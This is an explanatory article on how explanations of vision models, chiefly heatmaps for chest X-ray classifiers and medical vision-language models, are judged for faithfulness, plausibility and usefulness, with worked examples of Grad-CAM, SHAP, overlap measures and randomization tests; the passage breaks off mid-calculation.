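# Whether explanations of vision models match human understanding, and whether people can act on them

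## What an explanation of a vision model is, and what is asked of it

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the animal in a photograph, the disease in a scan or the answer to a question about a picture. Such models contain millions of numerical parameters, and neither users nor developers can tell from these numbers why a model produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore built methods for generating explanations. An explanation is anything that accompanies an output to account for it, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a list of properties, an altered copy of the picture or a paragraph of text. It may describe the model correctly, agree with the way people understand the image, or help someone make a decision. Published work often fails to distinguish between these three achievements.

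For example, a classifier might receive a chest X-ray and report cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, with a score of 0.87. Beside the score, the radiologist sees the same X-ray with a red patch over part of it. Radiologists themselves check for cardiomegaly by dividing the heart's greatest width by the chest's. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), a system for reading chest X-rays, counts the heart as enlarged if this ratio is at least 0.50 when the rays enter through the patient's back, or at least 0.55 when they enter through the front. The second threshold is higher because the heart looks bigger in that view.

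### How the model arrives at its output

An image classifier processes an X-ray in stages, starting with a grid of brightness values. The grid was 224 by 224 in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Small filters pass over the grid and respond to edges and changes of texture, and each later layer combines the responses of earlier layers into larger patterns. The network finally reduces the image to a list of numbers, its internal features. The classifiers examined in *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) had 1,024 of these features. For each class, the last step multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

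During training, an algorithm runs through many thousands of labelled X-rays and adjusts the network's parameters, of which Zech and colleagues' network has nearly seven million, until the scores fit the labels. The procedure does not specify that the network should use the ratio of heart to chest. Using any feature that predicts the label reduces the training error, whether that feature is the width of the heart or a pacemaker under the patient's skin. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for assigning it.

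A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. One part turns the image into features, much as a classifier does, and a language model then generates the answer word by word from those features and the question. Explanations of a classifier usually come from a separate method applied to the finished model, but a vision-language model can generate its own explanation by the same process it uses to generate answers. That explanation is another output of the model, not a record of how it computed its answer.

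### Four forms of explanation

The overlay in the example is a heatmap, or saliency map, which scores each region of the image by its importance to the output. *Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) displayed the 20% of the image to which a cardiomegaly classifier was most sensitive, which lay around the heart. A heatmap shows the user where the important region is, but the user has to work out why it matters. In the brain scan example in *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023), the map only links the highlighted region to the predicted tumour grade. The doctor has to supply the steps in between, which are that the region shows a certain feature and that this feature indicates a high-grade tumour.

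Concepts are properties of the image that people can name. A concept explanation gives the user these names instead of locations. For the X-ray, it might list "wide heart shadow", "pacemaker" and "fluid at the lung base", each with a number for its contribution to the score.

A counterfactual explanation shows the user the original X-ray and a minimally altered copy that the classifier labels "normal". A narrower heart in the copy suggests that the classifier relied on heart size, while an unchanged heart and a missing pacemaker suggest that it relied on the pacemaker.

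A written rationale explains an answer in prose. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) gives one for a question about heart size. One of its nine steps is the rule that a normal heart takes up less than half the width of the chest, and it concludes that this heart is not of normal size. The rationale reads like a radiologist's reasoning, but no step gives the width of the heart or the chest, so the comparison the rule requires is missing.

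In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew out four findings about what people want from an explanation. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, selected from many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also social, a transfer of knowledge that the explainer fits to what the listener already believes.

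The contrast matters most for images. "Why an enlarged heart rather than a normal one?" and "Why an enlarged heart rather than fluid around it?" are different questions about the same X-ray, and a single red patch on a heatmap does not show which one it answers. A counterfactual image includes the contrast. *Explainable AI* (2017), following the philosopher Peter Lipton, adds that a contrastive question is often easier to answer, because one needs only the difference between the two cases and not every cause of the event. Miller's findings concern explanations between people, however, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular image or heatmap helps its reader.

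### Faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness, actionability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Plausibility, or "human alignment", is how well it agrees with the explanation a person would give. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularize both terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models. They argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail on some inputs. They define plausibility slightly differently, as how convincing people find the explanation. Jin and colleagues use agreement with human rationales, which is easier to compute, typically as the overlap between the highlighted area and an area that an expert has marked. These two measures can disagree. In an earlier study by the same group, neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that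 missed some relevant features to heatmaps that included irrelevant ones, but both errors lower an overlap score.

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a specific task. The task matters because an explanation that helps an engineer predict the classifier's next mistake may not improve a radiologist's diagnosis.

An output or explanation is actionable if it leads someone to a specific decision that they would not otherwise have made. This definition follows *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which counts only decisions outside interpretability research as actions, and grades actionability by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. The decision does not have to be a better one, although Orgad and colleagues hope it will be. For example, a heatmap that leads a radiologist to abandon a correct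 diagnosis is still actionable.

### How the properties come apart

Suppose the red patch on a heatmap lies on a pacemaker. Sourget and colleagues found such cases using SHAP, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the score changes. Their heatmaps showed that pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, contributed to the score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly in two other classifiers. Pacemakers predict the label because people with heart disease receive them, but they do not enlarge the heart. If the patch correctly shows where the score came from, the map is faithful. It is also implausible, since no radiologist would cite a pacemaker as evidence of heart size. The map could still be very useful, because the radiologist can set the score aside and measure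 the heart, and the developer can re-examine the training data.

A faithful heatmap may still show only part of the shortcut a model uses. Zech and colleagues worked with X-rays from several hospital systems, and 33.7% of the images from one were labelled cardiomegaly, against 2.5% from another. Recognising the hospital therefore helps a network predict the label. They trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it identified both hospitals more than 99.9% of the time. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but they showed only the most influential regions. When Zech and colleagues divided the images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A developer who relied on the heatmap and covered up the token would have left most of the shortcut in place.

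If the red patch were on the heart, where a radiologist would put it, the map would be plausible, but that alone would reveal nothing about the classifier. A program that outlined the heart on every X-ray would match radiologists' judgment every time without using the classifier at all. The risk is greater with written rationales, because developers often train models to produce them using explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg give this as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. A sample rationale in *QoQ-Med* (2025) mentions a pacemaker on the X-ray and calls it a normal finding in some patients. That is medically sound, but it doesn't show whether the pacemaker influenced the model's conclusion about the heart.

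A heatmap can also mark the right region when the model uses the wrong property of it. Sourget and colleagues found this problem in photographs of the eye. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the size of the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the whole disc. The heatmaps marked the disc, but when the researchers changed how large an area around it was visible, they found that size affected the model's output. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma.

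*Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* infers from its heatmaps that the shape of the heart and its surroundings is enough to detect cardiomegaly, and that the relative size of the lungs probably matters less. That may be true, but a network that computed the ratio of heart width to chest width could produce a similar heatmap, because when the heart is half as wide as the chest, adding a millimetre to the heart's width changes the ratio about twice as much as adding a millimetre to the chest's.

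Plausible maps can do harm when the model's output is wrong. Jin and colleagues argue that people take a sensible explanation as a sign of a sound conclusion, so if a method is tuned to always look sensible, its explanations no longer help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues would prefer explanations that look odd when the model errs. This requires plausibility to track correctness, which high average plausibility does not ensure.

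A map can also be faithful and plausible and still not affect a decision. Suppose the classifier does respond to the width of the heart, and the patch covers the heart. A radiologist who has measured a ratio of 0.62 would report an enlarged heart without the map. If she has measured 0.52, the diagnosis depends on the direction of the beam, and the patch shows neither the ratio nor the direction. Help would be more useful in borderline cases like this. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows four X-rays on which its two classifiers disagreed about cardiomegaly, and a radiologist who measured them judged all four borderline.

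An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although every highlight would misdescribe the model. In the X-ray example, the equivalent would be a highlighted patch on the heart when the output is correct and on the background when it is wrong. The case is artificial, because whoever built such a system would need to know which outputs were wrong, but it illustrates why better performance with an explanation does not show that the explanation was true of the model.

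### What each kind of study can show

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim complained that researchers judged explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They asked for evidence instead, and sorted the possible evidence by how close it is to real use. The closest kind comes from experiments with real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want these experiments to include a comparison with explanations written by people. The next kind comes from experiments in which lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, or stating what would have to change for the output to change. The kind furthest from real use comes from tests without people, which score an explanation by a formal proxy for quality.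 These tests cost the least, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question.

Their scheme ranks studies by realism. It does not sort them by the property they measure, and for that a second division is necessary.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare heatmaps with regions that people marked | Plausibility | Whether the model used those regions |
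| Alter the image or the model and check the explanation against the result | Faithfulness, under the assumptions of the test | Whether anyone understands the explanation |
| Compare a model's internal features with human concepts | Whether the model has learned something people can name | Whether a given output depended on it |
| Ask people to rate explanations | Plausibility, in the sense of persuasiveness | Faithfulness and usefulness |
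| Ask people to predict the model's output | Usefulness for anticipating the model | Usefulness for the person's own work |
| Have professionals decide with and without explanations | Usefulness for the decision, and whether decisions changed | Whether the explanation was faithful |

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. That leaves indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

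A good score on one kind of study also does not guarantee a good score on another. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 participants learn to predict the outputs of image classifiers, some with heatmaps and some without. None of the faithfulness scores they examined predicted which heatmaps would help participants.

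## Comparing heatmaps with the regions people mark

Researchers measure how plausible a heatmap is by asking people to mark the relevant part of an image and computing how closely the map agrees with the mark. The comparison takes little computation, but the result depends on the heatmap method, the measure of agreement, and where the object or disease usually appears.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

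Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is among the most common heatmap methods for image classifiers. It starts from the network's last feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. DenseNet-121, which researchers often use for chest X-rays, turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 1,024 such maps of 7 by 7 cells. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the value of map k at cell (i,j), and let y be the score for the class in question before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

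The method then computes gradients. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) is the rate at which the score changes when the value of map k at that cell rises slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells (here 49) gives each map a single weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the score, and a negative weight means that more of it lowers the score. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

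L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(i,j))

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a cell over the heart their values are 2 and 3, so the total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, which the heatmap keeps. At a cell over the lung the values are 0.2 and 3, so the total is −0.5 and the heatmap shows zero. The last step enlarges the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the X-ray, so each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. This enlargement gives a red patch its smooth outline, but the map has no detail finer than a cell. The map also shows only evidence for the class, because the method discards the evidence against it.

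An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses the classifier's final weights instead of averaged gradients and keeps negative totals. It requires a network that averages each feature map and then applies a single linear layer. In such a network, the gradient of the score at every cell of a map equals the map's final weight divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same heatmap as CAM, except that it scales the values by a constant and removes the negative ones.

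LIME and SHAP cover parts of the image, run the model again and compare the scores. They work with any classifier because they do not use its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's LIME (2016) divides the image into patches of similar colour and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches covered. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch has one coefficient in the formula, which is its importance.

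Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. A patch's value is the average change in the score from uncovering it, across every order in which the patches could be uncovered. Suppose a cardiomegaly classifier gives a score of 0.10 with both heart and pacemaker covered, 0.40 with only the heart visible, 0.50 with only the pacemaker visible, and 0.87 with both visible. Uncovering the heart first adds 0.30, and uncovering it second adds 0.37, so its value is 0.335. The pacemaker adds 0.40 or 0.47, so its value is 0.435. The two values add up to 0.77, the difference between the scores with both visible and both covered. With n patches there are 2ⁿ combinations, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

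Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the score is to patterns present in the image, while LIME and SHAP measure how the score changes when parts of the image are removed. Two maps of the same output can therefore differ even when both methods work correctly. For vision-language models, researchers often map attention weights instead, which are the numbers that set how heavily the model weights each image patch when it computes its next word.

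### Measures of overlap

The most common measure is intersection over union, or IoU. Someone first sets a threshold and counts every pixel above it as highlighted. If S is the highlighted region and H is the region that a person marked, then

IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

The IoU ranges from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical regions. Suppose the model's region has 40 pixels, the human region has 50, and 30 pixels belong to both. The union contains 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5.

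The pointing game uses only the most important pixel in the heatmap. An image scores 1 if that pixel lies inside the human region and 0 otherwise. In the example, the most important pixel could be one of the ten highlighted pixels outside the human region. The score would then be 0, even though three quarters of the highlighted region lies inside it.

Attribution mass is the sum of the importance scores inside the human region divided by their sum over the whole image, so it needs no threshold. If the 40 highlighted pixels have equal scores and all others have zero, the 30 inside the region give an attribution mass of 30/40 = 0.75. The baseline is a map that is equally bright everywhere, which puts 20% of its mass inside a region that covers 20% of the image.

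Very different maps can have the same IoU. *Shared Interest* (Boggust et al., 2022), a method for comparing heatmaps with human annotations image by image, therefore adds two ratios: the fraction of the human region that the map covers and the fraction of the map that lies inside the human region. The table compares the map from the example with a broader, 100-pixel map that includes the whole human region.

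| Measure | 40 pixels, 30 inside the human region | 100 pixels, 50 inside |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 30/60 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Share of the human region covered | 30/50 = 0.60 | 50/50 = 1.00 |
| Share of the map inside the human region | 30/40 = 0.75 | 50/100 = 0.50 |

A radiologist might strongly prefer one of these maps even though their IoU is the same. Shared Interest combines the ratios with whether the prediction was correct, so a developer can find, for example, images where the map lay on the object but the model was still wrong.

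### From single images to whole models

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan extend this inspection of single images to an entire model by averaging the IoU or pointing game score over a dataset. They intend developers to report this average alongside accuracy and use it to detect shortcuts without having to guess in advance what those shortcuts are.

They tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training two classifiers to decide whether a person is smiling. The first learned from images in which black hair went with smiling and blond hair did not, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The second learned from images with equal proportions. On a test set with a weaker version of the same bias, the biased classifier was correct 93.6% of the time and the unbiased one 91.8%, so accuracy did not reveal the bias. The researchers then compared Grad-CAM maps with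 the position of the mouth. The most important point of the biased classifier's map never fell on the mouth, while the unbiased classifier's did in 26.3% of images. On a balanced test set, the biased classifier's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the other's was 92.4%.

A follow-up in the same paper shows that the choice of the mouth as the human region matters a great deal. Bang and colleagues trained three more classifiers on the balanced images, all with 92–93% accuracy, and compared their maps with several parts of the face. The first classifier's most important point was on the mouth in 84% of images. The second's was on the mouth in only 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. For the third, importance was divided between the mouth and nose. Judged by the mouth alone, the second classifier would look as suspect as the one that had learned hair colour. People also use cheeks, eyes and noses to recognise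 a smile, so a low score on one region may only mean that the region was too narrow.

Bang and colleagues also scored 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. The IoU and the pointing game ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The choice of heatmap method affected the results much more than the choice of metric. Scores ran from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, but only from 0 to 0.2 with a simpler method that uses the gradient at each pixel, so models can be meaningfully compared only with the same method. Some models were accurate but had low alignment, and others were the reverse. Alignment also did not predict how well a model's features transferred to a second dataset.

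A box around an object is a rough stand-in for a human explanation because it records only where the object is. A model that relies on colour alone can score well against a box around an apple. ClickMe maps, which record the parts of an object that people select as informative, come closer to what people use to recognise it.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

Medicine has better annotations, because radiologists can outline a disease. Later benchmarks followed the example of CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, on three types of convolutional network and ten findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination. Two radiologists outlined the findings as the reference. Three others outlined them again, so that the researchers could compare how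 closely the heatmaps and the radiologists each matched the reference.

The heatmaps consistently did worse than the radiologists. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, concluded that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" (quoted in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*). His conclusion was about the classifiers of 2022, but *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) reused the study's images and outlines to test whether GPT-4, GPT-5 and MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, could locate disease. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients. GPT-4 did well on findings that always occur in the same part of the chest and poorly on those that can occur in many places.

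That pattern raises a doubt about every overlap score. The heart is near the middle of almost every chest X-ray, and fluid collects at the base of the lungs, so a heatmap could often overlap with the regions radiologists mark without containing any information about the particular patient.

### How much of the score is position

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) compared heatmaps with boxes drawn by radiologists, mainly the 984 boxes around eight findings in ChestX-ray14. Qiu converted each heatmap into a box and created three controls, or "position nulls", of exactly the same size: one shifted, one placed at random, and one fixed at the centre of the image. For each finding, Qiu compared the heatmap boxes with the most successful control. If a heatmap has located the disease, its box should match the radiologists' box better than the control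 does.

The heatmaps often did not reliably beat their controls. A box counted as a hit if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologist's box, a lenient standard. Averaged over the findings, CAM scored 49.0% on a DenseNet-121, and the displaced boxes used as its controls scored 39.2%, about four fifths as much. Grad-CAM scored 54.7% and its controls 40.6%, about three quarters as much. For cardiomegaly, CAM's control scored 100%, so a box fixed in one place is enough to solve the task. On the other seven findings, CAM reliably beat its controls on two and Grad-CAM on three. When Qiu used IoU instead, the counts were two and four.

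The result was similar on CheXlocalize, where Grad-CAM scored 59.8% and the displaced boxes 60.6%. Both methods beat their controls there on two of eight findings, or three when Qiu used IoU.

To check whether anyone could beat the controls, Qiu ran the same test on the outlines drawn by the second group of CheXlocalize radiologists. These radiologists beat the controls on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings, depending on the details of the comparison. The test slightly favours them, since Qiu left out the few cases that only one of the two groups had marked. Even so, the controls can clearly be beaten, so the heatmaps' failures reflect flaws in the heatmaps rather than an impossible test.

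The result depended on which radiologists' outlines served as the reference, because the two groups disagreed about size. Outlines from the second group typically covered 68% of the area that the first group marked, although both had the same instructions. When Qiu treated the second group's smaller outlines as the prediction and the first group's larger ones as the reference, the radiologists beat the controls by IoU on seven of eight findings. With the roles reversed, they beat the controls on four.

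Box size also distorts comparisons between heatmap methods. If a predicted box is ρ times as large as the reference, its IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ, even when it contains the whole reference. On ChestX-ray14, the typical CAM box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, which caps the IoU at 0.17, while the typical Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times as large. Much of this difference is probably because Grad-CAM removes negative values. Qiu's rule keeps every cell above the midpoint of the map's range, so raising the lowest value from a negative number to zero raises the cut-off and shrinks the box. With the same classifier and map, raising CAM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 of the range improved its hit rate across all boxes from 52.7% to 58.8%, at a required IoU of 0.1.

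Qiu's controls use no medical knowledge, so they are easy to beat. A stronger control would place each finding where it occurs most often. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used this kind of control in an audit of four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. They compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' annotations in three public datasets and in an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). On typical cases, according to the news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the models' maps were no more accurate than templates built from average locations. The maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed dependence on the individual image only in atypical cases, where the finding was far from its usual place. A test set of mostly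 typical cases would have hidden this difference between the models.

Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, suggested to The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Localisation worsened when the researchers removed the diagnostic information. This fits his suggestion, since the name of a disease often indicates its likely location.

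Other medical vision-language models do worse still. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports that, across 643 radiologists' outlines from CheXlocalize, no heatmap method for these models placed more than 22% of its attribution mass inside the outlines. Qiu measured the median reference outline at 19% of the image, so a uniformly bright map would score almost as high on a typical case. Scores were higher on the pointing game, which checks only whether a map's peak falls inside the outline, even if most of its mass is elsewhere. The best method on that test, which multiplies attention by its gradient, scored 44–51%.

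The same paper moved the reference boxes rather than the predicted ones. On 637 cases from PadChest, another collection of X-rays, 3.7% of the base MedGemma model's attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 4.2% inside shifted boxes and 4.8% and 5.2% inside two kinds of random box. The maps did slightly worse than chance at finding the marked disease. Two classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays beat shuffled controls on every measure, so the images and the measures can't explain the vision-language models' poor scores.

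### When radiologists judge the maps themselves

An overlap score treats every pixel alike, but a radiologist may care more about some errors than others. In the Hyderabad audit, MAIRA-2 came first on overlap with the marked regions, but two radiologists who reviewed 124 cases rated MedGemma's maps higher. According to The New Indian Express, the researchers' explanation is that a radiologist needs to examine the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. A broad heatmap that includes that area may help more than one that fits tightly around the lesion.

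Two readers are too few to show what radiologists in general prefer. The neurosurgeons Jin's group studied, by contrast, tended to prefer maps that leave things out. The tasks may explain the difference, since a neurosurgeon grading a tumour looks for specific features, while the tissue next to a lung finding can also be informative.

Asking an expert to grade each map avoids the problem of drawing the right outline. *Cross-modal triage network* (Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta, 2026) presents a model that sorts chest X-rays into four levels of urgency, using the image and the referring doctor's stated reason for the examination. A radiologist graded 116 of the model's attention maps from 1, for maps focused on unrelated anatomy or equipment, to 5, for maps centred precisely on the disease. The locations were clinically acceptable in 54.3% of these maps. Only one radiologist graded them, so there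 is no estimate of how far a second would have agreed.

Even the acceptable maps may explain little about the urgency rating. Ghulam and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On their validation cases, the full model scored 0.909, a version given only the doctor's text scored 0.908, and a version given only the image scored 0.395. The image added almost nothing to this score once the model had the text, so even a well-placed map of the image is unlikely to show what decided the rating. The ratings also agreed poorly with a radiologist's own judgment on 100 cases, scoring only 0.14, compared with 0.93 against labels that software had derived from written reports.

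### What overlap can reveal about the model's reasons

Qiu's experiments show that a map can agree with radiologists without describing the classifier. One of the maps was made without the classifier, by a separate network that had learned from X-rays without any disease labels. It compared each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 reference X-rays and highlighted whatever was unusual. Qiu then multiplied this map by the classifier's CAM map to make another, called PACE. In an occlusion test, he covered parts of the image and checked how well CAM, Grad-CAM and PACE matched the resulting changes in the classifier's score.

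| Map, on DenseNet-121 | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the occlusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual patches only | 50.4% | Does not apply |
| CAM | 48.4% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.3% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 59.8% | 0.154 |

The map unrelated to the classifier agreed with radiologists about as often as CAM did. PACE agreed with them most often but was the least faithful to the classifier. Under two other rules for turning a map into a box, PACE overlapped less with the radiologists' regions than both CAM and Grad-CAM did. Its low faithfulness was more consistent, since it ranked last on all three networks that Qiu tested and again on CheXlocalize. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding the disease and CAM for understanding why the model predicted it.

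Jin, Li and Hamarneh object to overlap scores on more basic grounds, because a region marked by a person is not a ground truth for the model's reasons. If a classifier relies on pacemakers, a faithful map scores badly because it differs from a radiologist's outline of the heart. Such a mismatch need not mean the model is at fault. In an example from GLIMPSE, a heatmap method for vision-language models, the map for a picture of a sports match highlights the lines of the court instead of the players. A person asked to mark the important part might well outline the players, but court markings are good evidence of which sport people are playing.

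This objection rules out using overlap to rank heatmap methods by faithfulness, but it is weaker against using overlap to examine a model. The smile classifier whose heatmaps never highlighted the mouth had in fact learned hair colour, and Bang and colleagues found this by comparing the heatmaps with a region people had chosen. Such an inference requires a reasonably faithful heatmap and a human region that includes every legitimate basis for the answer. A region covering only the mouth fails the second condition for the classifier that looked at noses. A low overlap score is therefore a reason to investigate, but an independent test, like the balanced test set used for the smile classifiers, has to establish whether the model relies on the wrong feature.

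LLaVA-RAD, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, placed only 1.2% of its attention inside the true boxes in *Attention Without Grounding*. This low overlap is consistent with a model that hardly used the image. Companion work found independent evidence for this, as the model's answers with the image matched its answers from the text alone 99.1% of the time.

Researchers can also compare heatmaps with evidence they have checked against the model, instead of with a human outline. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates heatmaps on chest X-ray cases with causally validated visual evidence. A heatmap that misses this evidence has missed something that affects the model's answer, whereas a region outlined by a radiologist may not affect it.

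## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

A heatmap that matches a radiologist's judgment doesn't necessarily describe the classifier, so their agreement can't show that it does. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko call human evaluation unsuitable for this purpose. Experimenters therefore test faithfulness without a radiologist, by changing the model or the image and checking whether the heatmap fits the result.

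### Randomizing the model

A network's parameters hold everything it has learned, so a heatmap that describes the network must change when random numbers replace them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the top layer of a trained network, which produces the class scores, and recomputed the heatmap. They then repeated this with each layer below until nothing learned remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation and by two measures of visual similarity.

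The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on images of digits and clothing.

| Method | What it computes | Effect of randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes with each pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The weighted sum of the last feature maps | The map changes |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each step back through the network | Almost none |
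| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost none |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients summed along a path from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |

Guided Backprop's maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Such a map may look like a good explanation because people expect the evidence for "bird" to be where the bird's outline is.

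The outline survives in the last two methods because they multiply the gradient by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero and even random gradients trace the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the map from the randomized network correlated well with the original map. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily have missed this change.

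"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests whether the maps depend on the relationship between images and labels in the training data. Networks trained on shuffled labels memorized more than 95% of the training set but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still assigned positive importance to most of the handwritten digit. A map that doesn't change when the labels are shuffled can't explain how images relate to their labels. For example, if a heatmap of a medical scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

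*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted whichever object determined the label, and both it and the plain gradient passed the test. Such a difference is harder to detect with a photograph of a single object, because trained and untrained networks may both respond to the only thing in the picture. The failure that Adebayo and colleagues found is still a good reason not to use Guided Backprop for debugging, but it doesn't show that the method's maps never carry information about the model.

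Passing the randomization test means even less, because it shows only that the map depends on the parameters. A map of pure noise generated from the parameters would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The maps changed greatly after randomization, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion needs evidence about particular regions, which the test does not provide.

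### Hiding parts of the image

If a heatmap correctly identifies what the model relied on, removing the highlighted pixels should lower the model's score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko built two measures on this idea. The deletion measure removes pixels in order of importance and plots the predicted class's probability. A faithful map should produce a steep drop, and so a small area under the curve. The insertion measure starts from an image without content and adds the most important pixels first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is better.

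Deletion favours a map that sharply marks a small decisive region, while insertion favours a more spread-out map that also includes relevant context. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own heatmap method also does best on deletion.

Patch occlusion measures the effects independently of the heatmap. The experimenter divides the image into squares, hides one at a time, runs the model again, and then compares the effects with the map. For a yes-or-no question, the effect of hiding patch (r,c) is

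δ(r,c) = m(original) − m(patch hidden)

where m is the margin by which the model favours its answer. Suppose a model answers that the heart is enlarged. The table divides the X-ray into nine patches and gives the heatmap's value for each, followed by the measured δ. The heart lies in the middle and lower patches, and a pacemaker lies at the top right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
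| Top | 0.02; 0.1 | 0.06; 0.3 | 0.04; 1.2 |
| Centre | 0.08; 0.0 | 0.30; 0.4 | 0.12; 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0.05; −0.1 | 0.20; 0.2 | 0.13; −0.2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the patches on the two lists. For each patch, one takes the difference d between its two ranks. The top right patch is second from the bottom on the heatmap and first in measured effect, so its ranks are 2 and 9, and d² is 49. The nine squares add up to 120, and with n = 9 patches

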